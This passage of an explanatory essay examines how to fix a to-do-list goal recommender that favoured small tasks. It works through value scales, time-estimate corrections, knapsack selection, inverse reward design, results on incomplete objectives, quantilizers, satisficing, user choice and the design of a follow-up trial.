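Suppose the values that the woman with the novel gave on the old scale were the square roots of her true ones, and the new scale gets her to state the true ones:

| Goal | Hours | Old value | Old value per hour | New value | New value per hour |
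|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a novel | 2,000 | 100 | 0.05 | 10,000 | 5 |
| Learn conversational Spanish | 600 | 40 | 0.067 | 1,600 | 2.7 |
| Make a will | 8 | 10 | 1.25 | 100 | 12.5 |
| Learn to juggle | 100 | 3 | 0.03 | 9 | 0.09 |
| Clear the inbox | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The old order was inbox, will, Spanish, novel, juggling. The new one is will, novel, Spanish, inbox, juggling, which seems much more sensible.

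It is hard to get her to state those values instead of entering 100 again. With pairwise comparisons, she enters no numbers and only chooses which of two goals matters more. Five goals make ten pairs, which she could judge in a couple of minutes. But consistent answers only rank the goals, and the software needs a value for each goal to divide by hours.

Statisticians can sometimes estimate how much more one option is worth than another from how often people choose it. In the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method from 1952, a person chooses a goal worth v over a goal worth w with probability v/(v + w). They would then choose the novel over the inbox 99% of the time if it were worth 100 times as much, and 99.99% of the time if it were worth 10,000 times as much. Nobody will answer the same question often enough to tell those two rates apart.

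It might work better to ask her how many jobs like clearing the inbox would be worth as much as the novel. An answer of 10,000 gives the ratio directly. If she says no number would be enough, that is useful too, because it means the two goals don't belong on one scale.

Better values also help only if the formula uses them, which the 2022 points calculation may not have done.

### Better estimates of time

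Lieder and colleagues also suggested showing users how long similar goals had taken other people. They cite a 1979 paper by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who proposed moving a person's estimate towards the average for comparable cases:

corrected estimate = average + ρ × (own estimate − average)

Here ρ is the correlation between people's estimates and the actual results. The formula returns the average when the estimates are worthless (ρ = 0) and leaves them unchanged when they are perfect (ρ = 1).

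With ρ at 0.4 and invented averages, the woman's list would look like this:

| Goal | Her estimate | Others' average | Corrected hours | Value per hour (old values) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make a will | 8 | 10 | 9.2 | 1.09 |
| Clear the inbox | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.91 |
| Learn conversational Spanish | 600 | 800 | 720 | 0.056 |
| Learn to juggle | 100 | 60 | 76 | 0.039 |
| Write a novel | 2,000 | 4,000 | 3,200 | 0.031 |

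This correction can change the order of the goals, unlike multiplying every estimate by 1.39. The will overtakes the inbox, but the novel drops to last. If people underestimate long projects the most, accurate estimates will make value per hour favour small goals even more.

The averages may also be hard to get. Records of finished novels leave out everyone who gave up, and it isn't obvious whether to use all first novels for comparison or only those by people with full-time jobs.

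### Choosing goals to fit the available hours

Value per hour ignores how many hours the user has. Instead, the user could enter their available hours, and the recommender could find the set of goals with the highest total value that fits. This is the knapsack problem again, but it is easy to solve at this size. With five goals, software can check all 32 possible sets. Lieder and colleagues cite research that people typically pursue about 15 goals at once, which gives 32,768 sets, and a computer can check those almost instantly.

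With the woman's original values and hours, the best sets are:

| Hours available | Best set | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | Will, inbox | 11 |
| 700 | Spanish, will, inbox | 51 |
| 1,000 | Spanish, will, juggling, inbox | 54 |
| 2,010 | Novel, will, inbox | 111 |
| 3,000 | All five | 154 |

Every set includes the inbox because it takes too little time to displace anything important. But the novel can fit only if the user plans further ahead than the one month used in the 2022 application.

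The rule is also sensitive to errors in the estimated hours. If the novel needs 3,200 hours, the best set for 2,010 hours is the other four goals. A designer could reduce this problem by showing how the set changes as the estimates change, so the woman can see that the novel only just fits.

A simpler option is to rank the goals by importance and use time only for scheduling. The order would then be the novel, Spanish, the will, juggling and the inbox. If she has ten hours a week, she could reserve eight for the novel and use two for short jobs, starting with any that can't wait. She would finish the will and the inbox in the fifth week and the novel in just under five years. New small tasks would take time only from the two hours. The radiologists who were paid by the scan didn't put off the most urgent scans for better-paid ones, which gives some reason to think people can keep to a firm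 rule like this.

Ranking by importance alone, though, ignores how long a goal takes. It would put a goal worth 100 that takes 20,000 hours ahead of one worth 99 that takes 20. Subtracting a penalty for each hour, as the simulated travel recommender did, is a compromise, but someone still has to choose the size of the penalty. At 0.04 per hour, the novel scores 20, Spanish 16, the will 9.7, the inbox just under 1 and juggling −1, so juggling drops off the list.

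### Treating the formula as evidence

All these repairs depend on the designer finding the right formula. Inverse reward design, which Stray and colleagues suggested for feeds, treats the formula only as evidence of what the designer wanted.

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, give the example of Alice, who programs a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She forgets about lava because none of her test maps contains any. A robot that follows her formula literally may drive straight through lava. Their robot instead works out which true aims could have led Alice to write that formula for those maps:

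P(formula | true aim, test maps) ∝ exp(β × average true reward)

The average true reward measures how well a robot following the formula on the test maps would serve the true aim. The number β sets how competent the designer is assumed to be. From these, Bayes' rule gives a probability for each possible aim. On maps without lava, avoiding lava and ignoring it produce the same behaviour, so Alice's formula is no evidence against either. The robot then picks the route with the best worst case.

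The same reasoning works for goals. Value per hour is a special case of this score, with b equal to 1:

score = log(value) − b × log(hours)

When b is 0, the score ranks goals by value alone. Suppose the designer tested the formula only on chores that take an hour each. The logarithm of 1 is 0, so every b gives the same order, and the tests contain no information about how much hours should count. If every b between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the woman's top goal is:

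- the novel if b is below 0.42;
- the will if b is between 0.42 and 0.83;
- the inbox if b is above 0.83.

The inbox, the 2022 formula's choice, therefore has only a 17% chance of being right. A cautious system could divide each goal's score by the best goal's score at every value of b, then rank the goals by their lowest ratio. The will would rank first, with a lowest ratio of 1/10, followed by Spanish (1/30), the novel (1/40), juggling (about 1/67) and the inbox (1/100).

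That order depends on the comparison with the best goal. If the system used the worst raw score instead, the inbox would move from last to second. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had the same problem with their robot. They tried several reference points, and the results differed substantially.

In tests on simulated maps where 5% of the squares were lava, a robot using the method entered lava less often than one that followed the formula literally, even when the designer had given it no way to recognise lava. All the methods did worse when the robot saw the terrain only through a classifier trained on dirt, grass and targets. No human designers took part, and the researchers left studies with people to future work.

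Caution also makes the robot avoid good surprises, such as an unexpected pot of gold. A cautious goal recommender would similarly steer people away from ambitious goals whenever it was unsure of their worth. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be key to using the method well. A goal recommender can ask its user, rather than its designer, whether she wants to know what matters most or what she can finish soon.

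*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) extends the method to several formulas. A designer writes one for each environment, and the system treats them as evidence about a single underlying aim. The paper reports less work for designers and better results. A designer of a goal recommender could write one formula for chores and another for life projects, which is probably easier than writing one that suits both.

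### Measures that leave something out

Sometimes a formula entirely omits something people care about. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* that maximising such a formula can eventually leave people worse off than when they started.

Their model describes the world by several attributes, all of which a person values. The machine's objective includes only some of them, and limited resources mean the attributes can't all increase forever. In one example, the designers of a content feed care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being, but the objective includes only revenue and quality. The true value is the sum of all four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100.

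Suppose all four start at 4, for a total of 16, and none can fall below zero. The system first uses spare resources to raise revenue and quality to about 5.8 each, which raises the total to 19.7. It can then raise them further only by taking resources from the other two, and it ends with revenue and quality at about 7.1 each and the others at zero, for a total of 14.1. Anyone who checked early would have concluded that the objective was working.

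The general theorem says that the true value eventually falls below any level you choose, given three assumptions:

- The machine keeps going until it has pushed its objective as high as possible.
- Changing the world far enough in any direction is either impossible or undesirable.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough to do that much damage.

The first assumption doesn't describe a single suggestion, but an assistant that filled every free hour for years would come closer to it. A person's week fits the second fairly well, because hours spent on one thing aren't available for another. Whether the third holds is less clear. The loss from neglecting a novel is limited, because the woman can't have fewer than zero pages, but neglecting her health or her marriage could do far more harm.

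Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe two remedies. One is to keep everything outside the objective constant, so that any gain in the objective is a real gain. For example, the assistant could rearrange only the hours that the woman doesn't already spend on sleep, exercise and her family. This works only if the designer knows what to protect, which is hard when the designer has left things out of the objective without realizing it.

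The other remedy is to update the objective repeatedly. At each step, the person chooses the attributes with the highest "sensitivity", which is how much an attribute adds to true value relative to the resources it uses. Each step then makes the person better off, provided that the machine doesn't waste resources or change the world faster than the person can respond. Without the assumption about waste, the only safe policy is to switch the machine off immediately. In theory, combining both remedies leads to the best possible outcome. In Imbue's podcast interview *Dylan Hadfield-Menell, UC Berkeley/MIT*, Hadfield-Menell described such objectives as giving "local directions of improvement" instead of defining what someone wants in the long run.

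When the limited resource is time, sensitivity is also a kind of value per hour, but it measures the value of the next hour, and the person recalculates it as things change. However, the proof assumes that each extra unit of something good is worth no more than the last. A novel that is worth nothing until it is finished breaks that assumption, because all its value comes in the final hour.

Regular updates could still help the woman. Once she has cleared the inbox and made the will, ranking by value per hour puts Spanish first, then the novel, then juggling. Spanish would take 60 weeks at ten hours a week. At a monthly review, she could notice that she isn't writing and switch the next month's measure to pages written, which would put the novel first. If she reviewed her goals only every two years, she would finish Spanish before the first review.

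Updating works only if the reviewer can see what has gone wrong. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) examines systems that repeatedly revise the rewards used to train other programs, sometimes with a language model writing them. Programs with higher benchmark scores didn't reliably behave as intended. Human review fixed specific problems, but according to the paper, designers also need to check whether reviewers can observe the outcomes that matter.

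### Maximising less

If a formula is unreliable at the very top of the ranking, a system could follow it less strictly. In 2016 Jessica Taylor proposed "quantilizers", which choose at random from the options that score well. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) defines them formally. The designer picks a base distribution, such as an equal chance for every goal on the list, and a fraction q. The system draws from the top q of that distribution, ranked by score.

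The table shows the average value of the suggested goal on the woman's original scale:

| Drawn from | Pool when ranked by value per hour | Average value | Average value if ranked by value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 20% | Inbox | 1 | 100 |
| Top 40% | Inbox, will | 5.5 | 70 |
| Top 60% | Inbox, will, Spanish | 17 | 50 |
| Top 80% | All except juggling | 37.8 | 38.3 |
| Everything | All five | 30.8 | 30.8 |

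The top row of the value-per-hour ranking corresponds to the 2022 algorithm and the bottom row to random suggestions. With that formula, drawing from a larger pool raises the average value until the pool includes juggling, whereas with a good formula it only lowers the average. The woman loses 30 points on average when suggestions are drawn from the top 40% of a ranking by value, so a designer needs some idea of how bad the formula is before choosing q. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) leaves open how a system could set such a threshold for itself.

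Quantilizers guarantee that no option becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple. A random pick is very likely to be safe, whereas a strict search might find the rotten one. But a list of five goals is much smaller than that heap, and value per hour overrates small goals as a group, not just in rare cases, so the top of the ranking may consist mostly of small goals.

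The same work discusses where a trustworthy base distribution would come from. The woman's own list is a reasonable candidate, because she wrote every goal on it. The base is harder to choose for a language model that invents goals.

Another approach is to aim for a level that is good enough. The woman could set a minimum value of 10, which removes juggling and the inbox, and rank the rest by value per hour. The will would then come first, followed by Spanish and the novel. This keeps trivial goals off the list, but she could lose up to 90 points if she has time for only one goal.

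SatisfIA, a research project on AI agents that don't maximise, designs agents to aim for an expected result equal to a target, because an agent that only has to reach at least the target could still maximise. Suppose an agent wants four apples and can buy either three or six. Buying three with a probability of two-thirds and six with a probability of one-third gives an average of four. The project proves that its method can reach any target between the lowest and highest achievable averages, if the agent predicts the effects of its actions correctly.

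An agent can meet an average target by mixing extreme choices, as the project's researchers point out. With a target of 55 for the woman, it could recommend the novel half the time and the will the other half. The researchers therefore add criteria for choosing between plans that meet the target. They designed this approach for powerful AI agents rather than to-do lists, and so far only proofs and toy examples support it.

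### Letting the user choose

None of these changes addresses the drop in motivation that Lieder and colleagues attributed to a loss of autonomy. To remedy this, they proposed asking the user whether she wants to prioritise the top suggestion or pick another.

Experiments with smaller decisions support this. Yeung, Leung and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Choice Set Sizes and Moderations of Anxiety and State Emotions*, offered 652 people one, four or sixteen mental health exercises, which they could also decline. Compared with people offered one exercise, those offered several had more than three times the odds of doing an exercise and were more satisfied with their decision. Anxious people liked their chosen exercise more when they had sixteen options, although the researchers had expected that many to overwhelm them. Part of the benefit may be that a longer list is more likely to contain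 something suitable.

People also seem to do better with targets they pick themselves. *The Power of Autonomy* (Sachdeva, Somasundaram and Sharma, 2025) reports an eleven-week randomised experiment with 149 people. People in one group chose whether to cut their phone use by 10%, 20% or 30%, while those in another were assigned targets. The group that chose reduced its phone use more, although the targets were equally hard on average.

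*A functional analysis of personal autonomy*, by Zhang, Sankaran and Aarts, reports three experiments in which another person or an AI decided what participants would do, when, or how. Losing any one of these decisions reduced participants' sense of agency. An assistant that insists on the novel could therefore preserve some of the woman's sense of agency by letting her decide when and how to write it.

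Some people may prefer to have a goal set for them. *Effectiveness of Step Goal Personalization Strategies on Physical Activity* (Liu, Bijmolt and colleagues, 2026) studied a Dutch health app that let users set their own step goal or have an algorithm set one. Compared with users who kept the default goal, those who set their own gained about 3,800 steps a week, and those who used the algorithm gained about 4,300. The least active users gained about 5,100 steps with the algorithm and almost nothing with their own goals, while the most active users gained significantly only with their own. But users chose their own group, so those who chose the algorithm may have differed in other ways.

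Letting the user choose from a shortlist doesn't repair a bad ranking. Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, had 1,600 people play a game about containing wildfires. Players who picked from moves shortlisted by an AI did about 30% better than people playing alone and over 2% better than the AI alone. But that AI already played much better than unaided people, whereas the 2022 algorithm did worse than chance. The woman's top three goals by value per hour would be the inbox, the will and Spanish, so she couldn't pick the novel from a shortlist of three.

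A better shortlist would use several rules. It could show the most valuable goal, the one with the most pressing deadline and the quickest one, each labeled with the reason it was included. The woman would then see the trade-off when choosing among the novel, the will and the inbox.

Software can also teach people to choose better and leave the whole decision to them. *Leveraging automatic strategy discovery to teach people how to select better projects* (Heindrich and Lieder, 2024) describes a tutor that teaches a computer-generated strategy for comparing projects. In a task that resembled real project selection, people taught by the tutor made better decisions than two control groups. This seems promising for someone choosing between a few large goals, although participants didn't have to carry out the projects they picked.

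### Testing a repaired recommender

A designer could begin by running each rule on the same set of lists that people have already entered. This would show how often each rule picks the life goal, how many hours its suggestions need, and how often a small change in the estimates changes what it suggests. The test takes very little effort and would probably have exposed the bias towards small goals before the 2022 experiment began.

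A trial with users should change the scale and the ranking rule one at a time, because if both changed together, nobody could tell which had helped. With the open-ended scale, the will ranked first and the novel second, while ranking by importance put the novel first on either scale.

At least four groups should enter their goals in the same way. One group would receive a suggestion from the old formula, one a suggestion from the new rule, and one a random goal from their own list. The fourth would choose a goal themselves, a condition the 2022 experiment lacked.

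In the 2022 procedure, every participant named and rated their most important goal for the week before using the application. This step is worth keeping because it lets researchers compare each suggestion with what that person already planned to do, which removes some of the variation between people.

The trial would also need to be larger. Researchers would need about 145 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a third of a standard deviation, the size of the 2022 gap in usefulness. If people drop out at the same rate as in the career-coaching trial, researchers would have to recruit about 230 per group.

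Researchers should collect ratings on the day and then follow up. After a month, they could ask how many hours people had spent on the goal and, where possible, check a record such as a manuscript's word count. After a year, they could ask everyone, including those who had abandoned the goal, whether they would choose it again.

Lieder and colleagues suggested students looking for careers with a positive social impact as one group to design for. These students would have a real decision to make, and researchers could check a year later what they had done.
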